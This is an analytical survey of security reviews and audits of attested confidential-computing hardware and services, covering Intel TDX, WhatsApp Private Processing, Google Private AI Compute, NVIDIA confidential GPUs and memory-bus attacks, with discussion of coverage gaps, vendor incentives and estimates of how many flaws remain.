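Google had no TDX 1.0 machine to attack, so it relied on reading the source code. It found ten vulnerabilities, the worst of which scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A start-up program mishandled interrupts while handing back control, which could let untrusted code run with that program's privileges. Before the processors went on sale, Intel fixed nine of the vulnerabilities by changing the code and addressed the tenth by changing its guidance for BIOS developers. None of the ten received a public identifier, so anyone who judges TDX by its published vulnerabilities will miss them.

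Microsoft's engineers wrote an emulator, Cornelius, that runs Intel's TDX software on an ordinary Windows computer, and later published it. Their most relevant finding for attestation concerned live migration, a feature new in TDX 1.5 that moves a running virtual machine to another computer. A helper virtual machine at each end arranges the encryption keys for the transfer, and the migrating machine's measurements are sent with its data. A relying party used those measurements to judge whether the helper was trustworthy, but only the helper's keys protected the measurements in transit.

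Because of this circular trust, a host with a malicious helper could give its own virtual machine the measurements of a customer's machine. Intel's hardware would then use a genuine key to sign an attestation report containing the expected measurements, although the machine was running a different program. The forged report could even state that the machine did not permit migration. Intel fixed the flaw by keeping the record of the helper at the destination unchanged during the move, so that a malicious helper shows up in the report.

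Most of these flaws came from the complexity of the design. Aktas and colleagues classed only two of the ten flaws they found as memory errors and warned that a safer programming language would not remove the rest. Swidowski and colleagues put more weight on the language, arguing that several of their findings would not exist if Intel had written the module in Rust. That is true of some of the lesser flaws, but the most serious one they found was a logic error.

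### A virtual machine that changes after attestation

Version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. About 8,000 of the added lines define settings and tables, including those that migration needs. Google's second team concentrated on the changes. The worst vulnerability it found was again in live migration (CVE-2025-30513, severity score 7.9).

Each TDX virtual machine has attributes that appear in its attestation report. One permits migration. Another turns on debug mode, which gives the host full control of the machine, so a customer should reject any report that shows debug mode switched on. Aktas and colleagues had described the attributes as immutable. They wrote that if a report showed debug mode off, the customer could be confident that it had been off ever since the machine started.

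The new flaw let a malicious host change the attributes of any virtual machine that permits migration, although attributes are never supposed to change. When such a machine arrives from another computer, the TDX module checks its attributes while loading them. It did not check them again at the end, so the host could alter them in between. The host then had a copy of the machine in debug mode and could read everything in it. It did not need a second computer, because it could start a migration from a server to itself. Google's researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, point out that a migration can happen at any time in a virtual machine's life. An attacker could therefore wait until the machine had passed attestation and the customer had sent it secrets.

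The attestation report in such a case would be accurate, because debug mode was off when the hardware signed it, and nothing that happened later could alter the customer's signed copy. A fresh report might have revealed a problem, but the customer would have had no reason to request one. Swidowski and colleagues found that TDX cannot notify a virtual machine that the platform's firmware has changed, or that the virtual machine has moved to a platform with different firmware.

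Microsoft's team had reviewed the same feature, and Intel had responded to one of the team's findings by adding a check that an incoming machine permits migration. The 2026 attack changed the machine's attributes after that check passed. Intel's advisory (2026) lists module versions 1.5.20 and earlier as affected on several processor lines, so the flaw was probably already in the code that Microsoft's reviewers read. Intel's fix blocks the other way of setting up a machine once an import has begun.

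Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists this flaw under the twenty-first TCB recovery, whose default data lag a year behind its "early" data. Those dates and the dates of the fix and the disclosure show how far a passing report could be trusted for a machine that permitted migration.

| Date | Event | What a passing attestation report meant |
|---|---|---|
| Spring to autumn 2025 | Google finds the flaw and tells Intel | Debug mode was off at signing, but a malicious host could switch it on later, even with the latest production version |
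| September to December 2025 | Intel releases repaired versions | The same on any server without the repair, and relying parties had no public notice of which version to require |
| 10 February 2026 | Google and Intel disclose the flaw; Intel publishes new "early" reference data | A verifier with the early data rejects the old version as OutOfDate; a verifier with the default data may still call it UpToDate |
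| 10 February 2027 | The default data catch up | A verifier with either set of data can recognise the old version |

Swidowski and colleagues give Intel's two reasons for waiting until February 2026 to disclose the flaw. Updating such a privileged program disrupts live systems, so cloud companies need several months to test the fix and install it safely, and customers need time to change their attestation policies. Both reasons are sensible, but in the meantime relying parties accepted reports with a weakness known only to Intel, Google and perhaps some of Intel's other partners. The further year before the default data change is harder to justify to a customer with valuable secrets, since attackers can now read a full description of the flaw. Fortanix, a security company, advises anyone who runs a verifier to check that Intel's data are recent enough for their patching policy.

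The one defence relying parties had that did not depend on the patch was to refuse any machine whose attestation report showed that it permitted migration. Google states that it has never enabled live migration for these machines in production, and its customers can confirm this from their own attestation reports. A customer who wants migration needs both a patched server and a migration policy that stops the machine from moving to an unpatched one.

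### What AI added to the 2026 review

Three of the five vulnerabilities involve speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts which branch of a program it will need and starts running it early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain that an attacker may use to infer secret data. One common form of this weakness, known as Spectre, has no general hardware fix, so programmers must find each dangerous place in the code and add a barrier there.

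Google's team used the company's Gemini models to look for such places. They gave a slower, more capable model the code and documentation for one function at a time, with a description of what a real weakness requires, and had a faster model summarise the answers. The search covered 97 functions in about five hours and produced about 200 reports, nearly half of them duplicates. Many others described memory that the attacker could read anyway, or weaknesses too hard to exploit in practice. After three days of sorting, the engineers had 16 credible cases. Intel had already put barriers in nine of them, two were harmless on existing processors, and five were new. Intel assigned three CVE numbers to those five.

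These were the least severe of the published vulnerabilities, each with a severity score of 4.1. Gemini was less efficient at finding memory and logic errors, because its false reports often looked right and took a long time to disprove. It sometimes missed a safety check on the line before the supposed error. It also seldom reversed a conclusion within one conversation, so the engineers had a new session judge each report before a person read it. The whole module and its documentation were too large for Gemini 2.5 Pro to process at once. That model dates from 2025 and current models are far stronger, so the figures are a poor guide to what the same search would find today.

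Older tools were less useful. Frama-C, which tries to prove properties of code mathematically, raised several alarms about memory safety, all false. Live testing was more valuable. The team wrote a toolkit, TDXplore, to put real virtual machines into unusual states and show that a suspected attack worked. It also helped them discard ideas, such as an attack on one of the speculative weaknesses. The attack failed when they tried it, and Intel explained why the processor prevents it.

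Swidowski and colleagues published several negative results, which is unusual. In one case, they calculated that an attack on the encryption used in migration would take about 2,285 years. Such results are useful because they show which attacks the team considered and why it dismissed them. A list of vulnerabilities alone would not distinguish a safe component from one that nobody tried to attack.

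### The components nobody outside Intel read

The most important gap is MCHECK, which Intel delivers encrypted as part of a microcode update. None of the three TDX teams reviewed its source code. Aktas and colleagues warned that a flaw in it could compromise everything that starts afterwards, and conceded that "some aspects of the review are based on trust". Intel's recovery table shows that it disclosed flaws in MCHECK two years later, in May and August 2025, and Intel (2025) rated one of the August advisories high in severity. Customers could have learned from the published reviews that MCHECK was unexamined, but not that it was faulty.

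The reviews also left out the quoting enclave, the SGX program that holds the signing key and produces the final signature, although the teams did study how the TDX module gathers the contents of an attestation report. The reviews therefore give some evidence about coverage and a good deal about enforcement, but little about genuineness.

The 2026 team also excluded attacks that rely on observing which parts of memory a virtual machine uses. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google itself published a paper on such attacks. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises their claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a protected machine by observing its use of shared parts of the processor. Intel replied that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software whose memory use does not depend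 on secrets. Much ordinary software is not written this way, so its users get less protection than they might expect given that every vulnerability listed in the review was fixed.

None of the teams lists rebuilding the shipped program among its tasks, so the reviews do not establish that the shipped program matches the source code. Some of what Google read in 2025 was not in the product, because certain speculative weaknesses existed only in an early release that Intel had supplied for the review. Testing a production version on a real machine reduces this problem, because an attack that works there proves that the flaw is in the shipped program, but it cannot show that the rest of the program matches the source.

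### Estimating the flaws that remain

The TDX reviews found ten, six and five vulnerabilities in turn. The teams looked at different code with different access for different lengths of time, so the falling counts are not good evidence that few vulnerabilities are left. A better way to estimate how many remain would be capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the first must have included most of the fish in the lake.

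Suppose two teams separately review the same version of a program. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The first team thus found 10 of the second team's 15 flaws, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all flaws, the program contains 30. In general,

estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both.

If two lists of 20 and 15 flaws have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The lists contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain unfound. If they had only three flaws in common, the estimate would rise to 100, with 68 still unfound.

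The method assumes that no flaws appear or disappear between the two searches, that the teams work independently, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. The last assumption rarely holds for software. Two teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same subtle ones, so the overlap is too large, which makes the estimate too low.

For TDX, even the first assumption fails. Intel repaired the ten flaws of 2023 before the product went on sale, so later reviewers could not have found them again, and the lack of overlap is no evidence of the total number of flaws. Intel then added the 34,862 lines, which introduced new flaws. The searches were also not independent, because Swidowski and colleagues knew the earlier results and deliberately concentrated on newer code.

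The AI search comes closest to a recapture, because a repaired speculative weakness stays marked in the code by the barrier beside it. Of the 14 cases that were real on existing processors, Intel had already dealt with nine, which suggests that its earlier work had caught roughly two thirds of the weaknesses this kind of search can recognise. The sample is very small, and it can't show how many weaknesses both Intel and Gemini overlooked. For a proper estimate, a vendor could give the same version to two teams and keep them from comparing notes until both had finished. That would double the cost and delay repairs, which is probably why nobody did it here.

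Later disclosures are more informative than these calculations. On 11 August 2026, Intel disclosed the three TDX flaws that its own staff had found. They affect module versions up to 1.5.28 on some processors, although versions from 1.5.24 onward include fixes for Google's findings. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warn that the TDX flaws disclosed that day, these three and others, could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks. The bulletins also list at least eight vulnerabilities affecting SEV-SNP since the 2022 review, one of which Google discovered. An AMD flaw from April 2026 involves the routing of memory addresses to devices, as did a problem found with the plug-in card four years earlier.

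New features regularly introduce flaws. Four of the six vulnerabilities in Microsoft's review and three of the five in Google's second review concern migration. Customers who never migrate a machine still face some of this risk, because the code is present in the module and a malicious host can call it. Swidowski and colleagues asked Intel to let operators switch off whole features at start-up and to show in the attestation report that they are off. A relying party could then refuse platforms that had features it did not need switched on.

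### When the reviewer is also a customer

Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all use TDX to protect their cloud customers' data, according to CRN's *Intel*, a trade-press article on the 2026 review. A buyer this large has reasons to look hard for flaws. Unlike most outsiders, it can also get unreleased code, meet at length with the designers, and use its influence to have a flaw repaired before launch. The ten repairs to TDX 1.0 are good evidence that such reviews work.

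The same buyer also wants the product to succeed, and the companies' publicity reflects this. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* presents the AMD review as a way to build trust in the technology behind its own services. Valamehr's article for Intel concludes that the 2026 review makes Google's cloud more secure. The reviews of SEV-SNP and TDX 1.0 both conclude that the technology "meets a high security bar". Neither defines the bar, and the TDX team reached its verdict without seeing MCHECK's source. The reviews' findings and exclusions are much better evidence than the verdict, because other engineers can check them.

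Intel also set the disclosure date and decided which findings counted as vulnerabilities. The 2026 review lists among its lesser items an error that lets the module read past the end of its data, though it is much like one of the five official vulnerabilities. Another lesser item lets a malicious host shut TDX down. Intel does not plan to change this because it never promised that the host would keep the service running. The total of five therefore depends partly on Intel's threat model. The reviewers describe their cooperation with Intel at length but not the contract behind it, so readers cannot tell whether Intel could have kept a finding out of the review.

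Commercial interest does not seem to have stopped the reviewers from reporting problems. Google's engineers described in detail an attack that defeated the purpose of TDX, and they listed what they had not examined. They also criticised the lack of notice about firmware changes because it forces customers to trust cloud providers, including Google, to install updates promptly. Microsoft competes with Google for customers and has no obvious reason to protect Google's earlier conclusions.

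A customer who fears that Intel and a cloud company might collude needs evidence from someone independent of both. After the first Google review, Intel published the source code of the TDX module and its loaders. Anyone can now repeat the review and test the published findings, but only for the components that Intel chose to open.

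## Audits of running services that depend on attested hardware

A service can leak its users' data even if the chip it runs on works as the vendor promises. The service's developers decide what the chip measures, what the user's app checks and what happens when a check fails. Auditors of running services focus on these decisions. They usually assume the processor works as promised and ask whether the company running the service could still read the data.

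### WhatsApp's private AI processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, which stops its owner, Meta, from running an AI model on them in the ordinary way. Meta built Private Processing to offer users AI features such as summaries of their unread messages. Meta (2025) promises that nobody, including Meta and WhatsApp, can access the messages during processing.

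The phone sends the messages to the orchestrator, a virtual machine that AMD's SEV-SNP protects from Meta's own hypervisor. The orchestrator uses two other machines, both with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One writes the summary, and the other checks it against Meta's standards. The phone checks the orchestrator's attestation report before it sends anything, and the orchestrator checks the other two machines. The phone also requires proof that the internet company Cloudflare has recorded the orchestrator's measurement in a public log, where researchers can find it and examine the program. Another company, Fastly, relays the traffic and removes the user's IP address so that Meta cannot steer a chosen person's messages to a machine it has tampered with.

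Meta hired the American security firm Trail of Bits to audit WhatsApp Private Processing before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 engineer-weeks of work by six consultants in February 2025. The consultants had the source code and the deployed machines, and could start those machines with modified hypervisors and disk images. They assumed the attacker might be a Meta engineer with physical access to the servers. They did not consider fault injection or similar physical attacks on chips in Meta's data centres, a backdoor added by AMD or NVIDIA, or the theft of either company's root key. They also did not review either company's firmware.

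The auditors reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. Four of those eight could have led a phone to send its messages to an attacker even though the attestation report it accepted was correctly signed.

### Two failures of coverage

When the virtual machine starts, the host gives it a disk image with settings, certificates and log proofs. The chip does not measure this disk. One file on it set environment variables, named values that Linux programs read as they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen code library into a program before it runs. A Meta engineer could have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as a log proof, and used LD_PRELOAD to run it with full privileges. The library could then have replaced the service with a copy that sent users' messages out through the logs, and the attestation report would have looked the same as an unmodified machine's.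 Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.

The hypervisor also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain short programs that the operating system runs while it sets up each device. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a fake device with a program that wrote a number to a memory location they chose, then confirmed from inside the virtual machine that the number was there. A malicious hypervisor could have used this method to obtain messages or encryption keys. The chip did not measure the tables at launch, so again the attestation report would not have changed. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that compares the tables with an expected fingerprint. The chip measures that fingerprint, so Meta cannot change it without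 changing the attestation report.

In both cases the chip measured what Meta had set it up to measure. AMD already knew about the attack through ACPI tables and recommends that its customers add software to measure those tables. A reviewer of SEV-SNP alone could not have found that WhatsApp's settings disk was unmeasured, because each service has its own disks, tables and settings. An auditor with a modified hypervisor can change these inputs one at a time and see whether the attestation report changes. This is the most direct evidence of what the report covers that an outsider is likely to get, but it extends only to the inputs the auditor thought to change.

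### Two failures of checking

The certificate for an AMD chip's signing key states the firmware version. The attestation report also contains a version number, but the firmware itself fills it in. WhatsApp's app relied on the number in the report, so an attacker who had taken over old, vulnerable firmware could have made the firmware report the latest version. The old firmware could not have signed with the newer version's key, so the certificate would still have shown the old version, but the app did not compare the two. The app now compares them and requires a minimum version set in its own code.

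The app also could not tell whether an attestation report was recent. Each report contained a fingerprint of the server's public key, which tied the encrypted connection to the measured machine, but no nonce from the phone. The server could therefore use one report for any number of connections, and so could anyone who stole the matching private key. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers might have exploited this. The engineers would buy an ordinary AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp image on it and extract the private key by tampering with the memory. They would then install a fake server, which would not need an AMD chip, inside Meta's network and read every conversation that passed through it. Meta's servers now put a nonce from the phone into each attestation report, so a stolen report cannot be used for a new connection.

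AMD's design provided a defence against both attacks, but the app didn't use it. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits predicts that other developers will make similar mistakes. It recommends testing what a service does when a component misbehaves or receives malicious data, which would have caught many of the 28 issues. Ordinary testing would probably have missed these two flaws, because an app that omits a check works normally with honest servers.

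### What Meta repaired and what it left

The consultants returned in April and May 2025 and spent five engineer-days examining the fixes. Meta had resolved 16 of the issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. The resolved issues included six of the eight rated high. One of these was that the service never checked attestation reports from its GPUs, so an engineer could have connected a device that posed as a GPU and recorded the data.

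Meta only partly resolved the remaining two high-severity issues. Outsiders still cannot rebuild the virtual machine images from source code, which limits what they can learn about correspondence. The other issue, which concerns genuineness, was that the app accepted attestation reports from any AMD chip, whoever owned it. Keys that researchers have extracted from AMD chips are freely available online, and AMD still issues seven-year certificates for those chips. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of the certificate for every chip in the service, and considers this sufficient. Hess and colleagues are less satisfied, because nobody outside Meta can tell from the log where a chip is or whether somebody has tampered with it. They recommend that Meta issue its own certificates to approved servers, keep the servers in locked enclosures with tamper-evident seals, and let third parties inspect them.

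Meta gave a reason for each issue it left unresolved. The auditors rated three of these issues low severity and the other five informational, a rating that means no immediate risk.

| Issue left unresolved | Severity | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta could narrow down a user by region | Informational | Such attacks become difficult as the number of users grows; it plans to change how phones obtain access tokens |
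| The app can log sensitive data | Low | It relies on code review and on collecting little data |
| Other data about users could help identify them | Informational | It has seen no evidence that these logs defeat the protection |
| An attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer | Informational | It is working on new encryption; anonymity makes the attack unlikely |
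| The length of a reply is visible | Low | A sophisticated attack would reveal very little about unidentified users |
| Fingerprints of private files, such as model weights, omit the file names | Low | These files cannot run unmeasured code; internal controls limit the attack |
| Splitting text into tokens may leak it through the processor's cache | Informational | It will follow the research and keep strengthening its systems |
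| Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite the log's history | Informational | Two companies would have to collude; later versions will not rely on a particular third party |

Most of these decisions are defensible, but the responses about logging and file names rely partly on Meta's internal code review and access controls. Private Processing is supposed to protect users from Meta's own engineers, so users have little reason to accept those controls in place of a technical fix. The response about tokens is also weak. A hostile host can learn much about which parts of the cache an SEV-SNP machine uses, and Hess and colleagues had suggested splitting the text into tokens on the phone instead. They did not try the attack, so its practical severity is unknown.

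The audit report's executive summary counts the issue with file names as resolved, but the detailed review of the fixes lists it as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons for not fixing it.

### A parallel audit of the same service

Meta also hired NCC Group, which spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one open because of planned development and accepted the risk of four. At least five problems appear in both audits, including the unchecked firmware version and the visible length of messages. NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could attach extra network connections to the virtual machine, which might let private data escape. The two lists are a poor basis for a capture–recapture estimate of the total number of problems, because Meta was changing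 the code while the teams worked and the firms divide problems into findings differently.

The two firms assessed the risk of physical attacks differently. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered such attacks improbable because an attacker would need access, special tools and time to experiment. Their judgment assumed a check that only chips owned by Meta were in use, but Trail of Bits found that Meta had only partly met this condition. Hess and colleagues also pointed to cheap published attacks on two older generations of AMD processors and recommended that Meta use only newer ones. There was no published attack on the newer generation at the time, which is weak evidence that none was possible.

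Neither firm examined how AMD or NVIDIA manages its keys. NCC Group notes that SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential mode are fairly recent and have an "imperfect track record". Users also have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in programs whose source code it keeps private, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Those two companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so the users' protection ultimately rests on the companies' fear for their reputations, as Bakos Lang and colleagues point out.

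### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute runs AI models for phones in Google's data centres and is meant to keep users' data as private as if it had never left the phone. Ten NCC Group consultants reviewed it in 2025, spending a total of 100 person-days. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work was divided.

| Phase | Person-days | Work |
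|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, April–May | 21 | Architecture of the whole system |
| Phase 2, stage 1, June–September | 20 | Encryption and attestation between the phone, the front-end server and the internal servers |
| Phase 2, stage 2, same months | 44 | Front-end source code, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the log of approved programs, and limits on contact with other Google services |
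| Phase 3 | 15 | Writing and reviewing the public summary |

The scope excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform that protects the system's general-purpose servers and the phone apps that use the service. The models run on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI. The architecture review included the TPU platform, but the detailed work in phase 2 did not cover the chip.

NCC Group reported 11 findings: three of medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, which could interrupt the service but not expose data. The third could let Google identify who sent a request. A phone obtains an access token from one Google server and then sends its request to another through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. If only one person was using the service at that moment, Google could link the two events by their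 timing. Google replied that the large number of users makes such matching difficult. All 11 findings have the status "Reported". Google told NCC Group that it had fixed some problems and was working on others, but the summary describes no retest like the one at WhatsApp.

NCC Group's consultants also had to accept several of Google's statements about its internal systems. They lacked permission to look at crash records directly, so Google showed them by screen share that a deliberate crash left no copy of the program's memory. Google's documents state that only three programs handle raw user data, and NCC Group could not feasibly confirm that no other program received the data. The team gave more than 370 connections to other services only a light review, and some of the links Google had supplied led to no results.

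Another weakness of Google's design is that Google checks that its own servers are genuine on the user's behalf, whereas WhatsApp's app checks an attestation report itself. The phone encrypts its data with a public key that came with its software, and a Google service called Keystore holds the private key. Keystore decrypts data for the front-end server only if that server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all the tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

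### The chip builder's power

Anderson and colleagues argue that no design could have removed the need to trust the maker of the AI chip. A model has to run on a physical device that has access to the data being processed. Whoever designs and builds that device can add a hidden channel that sends the data elsewhere, and cannot give up this power even if they want to. The channel would be in the circuits, so it would work regardless of what software the chip measures.

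Two techniques could keep readable data off the chip. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer, but the best known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models. Multi-party computation splits the data into disguised shares held by several independent companies, which can recover the original only if all or most of them collude. It is also currently impractical for AI models. Both techniques can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

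Users of Private AI Compute have to trust Google as the chip maker. NCC Group concludes that the system gives strong protection against a single rogue employee, and that outsiders could obtain user data "only if Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google could, for example, have Borg Prime authorise a modified front-end server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. Hiding users' internet addresses would then be the only protection left, and it would not help if the relay company colluded with Google.

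The argument about chips is sound, but it supports less than NCC Group concludes from it. It shows that users must trust whoever builds the chip, which need not be the company that runs the service. AMD and NVIDIA could add a hidden channel to the chips used in WhatsApp's service, but Meta could not do so without their help. The argument also does not make Borg Prime's role unavoidable. Anderson and colleagues accept that role because Google could already cheat through its TPUs. However, Google would have to plan such a change while designing or making the chip, and every altered chip would contain physical evidence of it. A false authorisation would be much easier to arrange and might leave traces only in Google's own records. If phones checked attestation reports themselves, they would still depend on Google's chips, but Google could no longer cheat with a false authorisation.

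### Google's plans for outside inspection

By November 2025, Google was publishing fingerprints of the programs its servers run, and Pixel users could see in a network log when their phone contacted those servers. A published fingerprint commits Google to a particular program but doesn't show what the program does. Any further check required access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and people it gave access to could verify that nobody had compromised the service.

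Google said that future releases would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from the phone and the server, and confirm that it included only programs that Google had endorsed and third parties could examine. It also promised further audits, wider access to code and programs, and rewards for researchers who find vulnerabilities in the service. All of this was still planned when NCC Group published its summary. Anyone relying on the service now has reason to check which of these promises Google has kept, especially the first, which would make a false authorisation much harder to hide.

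Anderson and colleagues also found that the instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the keys endorsing a program were the right ones, so an auditor who followed the instructions could have approved a program endorsed with an attacker's key. The researchers could not tell whether some programs read security settings from files that the log did not track, which would be the same kind of gap in coverage as WhatsApp's unmeasured disk.

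### Confidential Space and an outside verifier

Google's Confidential Space, a cloud product for running programs on sensitive data, divides trust among more companies. NCC Group reviewed it in 2022 and again in 2025, after Google had added support for Intel's TDX, Intel's Trust Authority and data stored with Amazon. Amazon releases the customer's data based on a signed token that Trust Authority issues after a successful check. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, tested this arrangement mainly on live machines. They found no major vulnerabilities, and their most notable findings were low-severity gaps in software hardening.

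Pey and colleagues conclude that the arrangement removes the need for implicit trust in Google, but their own threat model suggests that some trust is still needed. Intel's service downloads Google-signed reference values and policies from a store in Google's infrastructure. An insider who could alter that store might get Intel to accept a machine with modified firmware. They list signature checks and an audit trail as existing defences, and recommend that Google require several people to approve each change. The separation is still valuable because an attacker who took over Intel's verifier would also need an accomplice inside Google.

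Customers can undo this protection with an incomplete policy. Confidential Space has a debug version, which allows an operator to log in to the machine. Trust Authority's token contains the evidence needed to tell the versions apart, but if the customer's policy at Amazon does not require the production version, a program running on the debug version can also obtain the data. NCC Group found no existing control against this mistake beyond Google's documentation, which does not make the importance of the check obvious to every reader. WhatsApp's app had a similar flaw, in that it received evidence of the firmware version in the key's certificate but did not check it.

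Pey and colleagues excluded TDX itself from their scope, just as the auditors of the other two services had accepted SEV-SNP. All of these teams therefore trusted the chip makers that the processor enforces its protections, that it has no hidden functions and that the chips are uniform. A service audit can become outdated even if the service doesn't change. For example, Intel disclosed flaws in TDX in August 2026, a year after NCC Group finished its work on Confidential Space.

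## Tests made without the vendor's help

Anyone can buy a server with an attested processor and attack it. The buyer controls the hypervisor and has physical access to the hardware, as a dishonest cloud operator would, and can publish the results without anyone's permission. Someone who rents a machine can do less, because the cloud company controls the hypervisor, but can still test the attestation procedure. For example, in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS used early-access machines in Google's cloud to test whether a customer could attest both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

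Outsiders also have the vendor's white papers, patents, talks and security bulletins, and any source code it has released. They usually lack the rest of the source code and the circuit design, and they cannot ask the vendor's engineers when the documents are unclear.

### NVIDIA's confidential GPU seen from outside

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University set out to reconstruct how NVIDIA's confidential mode works. They presented the paper at MLSys, a machine-learning conference. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs, but the platform could protect only one GPU at a time, so the results do not cover groups of GPUs.

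NVIDIA has published the source code of its attestation tools and of two drivers that run in the operating system's kernel. The researchers added code to these drivers to record what they sent to the GPU and received from it. The GPU's firmware is closed, and so are the main parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. In slides for the 2026 conference, Gu and colleagues describe the approach as "infer the unknown from the known". To observe CUDA indirectly, the team gave it a modified copy of the encryption library it uses and logged every call. They then compared these records with NVIDIA's patents.

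In confidential mode, a GPU should hide most of its control registers, which hold its settings and status, from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the region through which the host reaches the registers, with the mode off and then on. The share of positions that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. This fits NVIDIA's statement that a limited set of registers stays open for managing the GPU. No public document explains what all 1,042 do, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. An unexplained register is weak evidence of a hidden function, but an outsider cannot rule one out.

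The team also followed the attestation procedure from the processor's side. The GPU's report has room for 64 measurements, and a chain of five certificates connects the key that signs it to NVIDIA's root. Three of the five come from the driver, which an attacker might have altered, so NVIDIA's verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. The researchers describe no flaw in this procedure.

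They did find weaknesses in the connection between the processor and the GPU, where a malicious host can watch and alter the traffic. The protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on 44 keys at start-up and use them on six kinds of data path.

| Data path | What the host could still learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the queue's bookkeeping is readable; by changing it, a host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
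| Memory transfers through the control processor | Large transfers take longer, so timing may reveal their size |
| Reports of memory errors | A counter shows when an error occurs; low risk |
| Shared addressing of processor and GPU memory | Some queue data are unprotected; signatures on the commands should stop a host from substituting its own |
| Erasing of GPU memory | The host can read the commands and tamper with the signal that erasing has finished |
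| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Some of these results rest on extensive measurement. The team timed 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one virtual machine and identified 1,588 types of command from a list in NVIDIA's development kit. None of the leaks in the first five rows revealed the contents of a customer's data, but datasets and model weights travel mainly by the CUDA path, the one the team could not assess.

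### Where the researchers had to guess

NVIDIA has given conflicting accounts of which part of the GPU produces the attestation report. In a 2023 talk, its speakers said it was the Foundation Security Processor, which starts first and checks the firmware of other components. The company's patents describe a separate security engine, SEC2, as producing the report. Gu and colleagues think SEC2 is more likely and suggest that NVIDIA moved the function as the design evolved. However, they link the certificate that identifies the GPU to the start-up code of a third component, the GPU System Processor.

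They argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because both candidates lie inside the boundary the user has to trust. That is right for a relying party, who must trust the whole GPU anyway. The answer matters more to an auditor, who needs to know which firmware to examine and which component's failure would let somebody forge a report.

The account of CUDA is openly speculative. The researchers saw which keys CUDA requested and worked out what it would have to encrypt for NVIDIA's promise to hold, but they could not observe whether it did so. They also found that the driver never uses a key reserved for erasing memory, and guessed that NVIDIA plans to encrypt those commands in future. An engineer at NVIDIA could probably have answered both questions in minutes.

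Gu and colleagues reported all their security findings to NVIDIA's incident response team. They recommended encrypting the exposed bookkeeping and disguising the differences in timing. Neither the paper's conclusions nor the 2026 slides mention a reply from NVIDIA, so a customer cannot tell from either source whether NVIDIA accepts the findings as flaws.

### What NVIDIA promises to resist

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the company's threat model, which includes software attacks, attempts to return to old software, the replay of old data and "basic physical attacks". It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give an example of an excluded attack, in which someone opens the GPU's package to probe its internal connections or memory. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the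 chip. That is a reason to expect few such attacks, but it does not show that the GPU would withstand one.

When a customer uses eight Hopper GPUs together, the data they exchange over NVIDIA's own links is unencrypted, but the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic.

One of NVIDIA's stated goals depends on a protection that neither Intel nor AMD claims to provide. Nertney and Mandakolathur class the use of interposers, devices that sit on a connection and observe or alter its traffic, as a basic physical attack, and they name the processor's memory bus as one of the connections to protect. But they leave the encryption of that memory to the processor's maker, and Intel and AMD both exclude interposer attacks from what they promise to protect against.

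### Attacks on the memory bus

Server memory is in modules outside the processor, which anyone with access to the machine can remove. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it there. Between late 2024 and October 2025, academic researchers published four attacks on this arrangement.

BadRAM came first and, according to SecurityWeek, needed $10 of equipment. The researchers altered a memory module to misreport its size, which led the processor to use two addresses for the same memory location. SEV-SNP's enforcement failed, because an attacker could reach memory it should have protected. AMD treated this as a flaw and released firmware to counter it.

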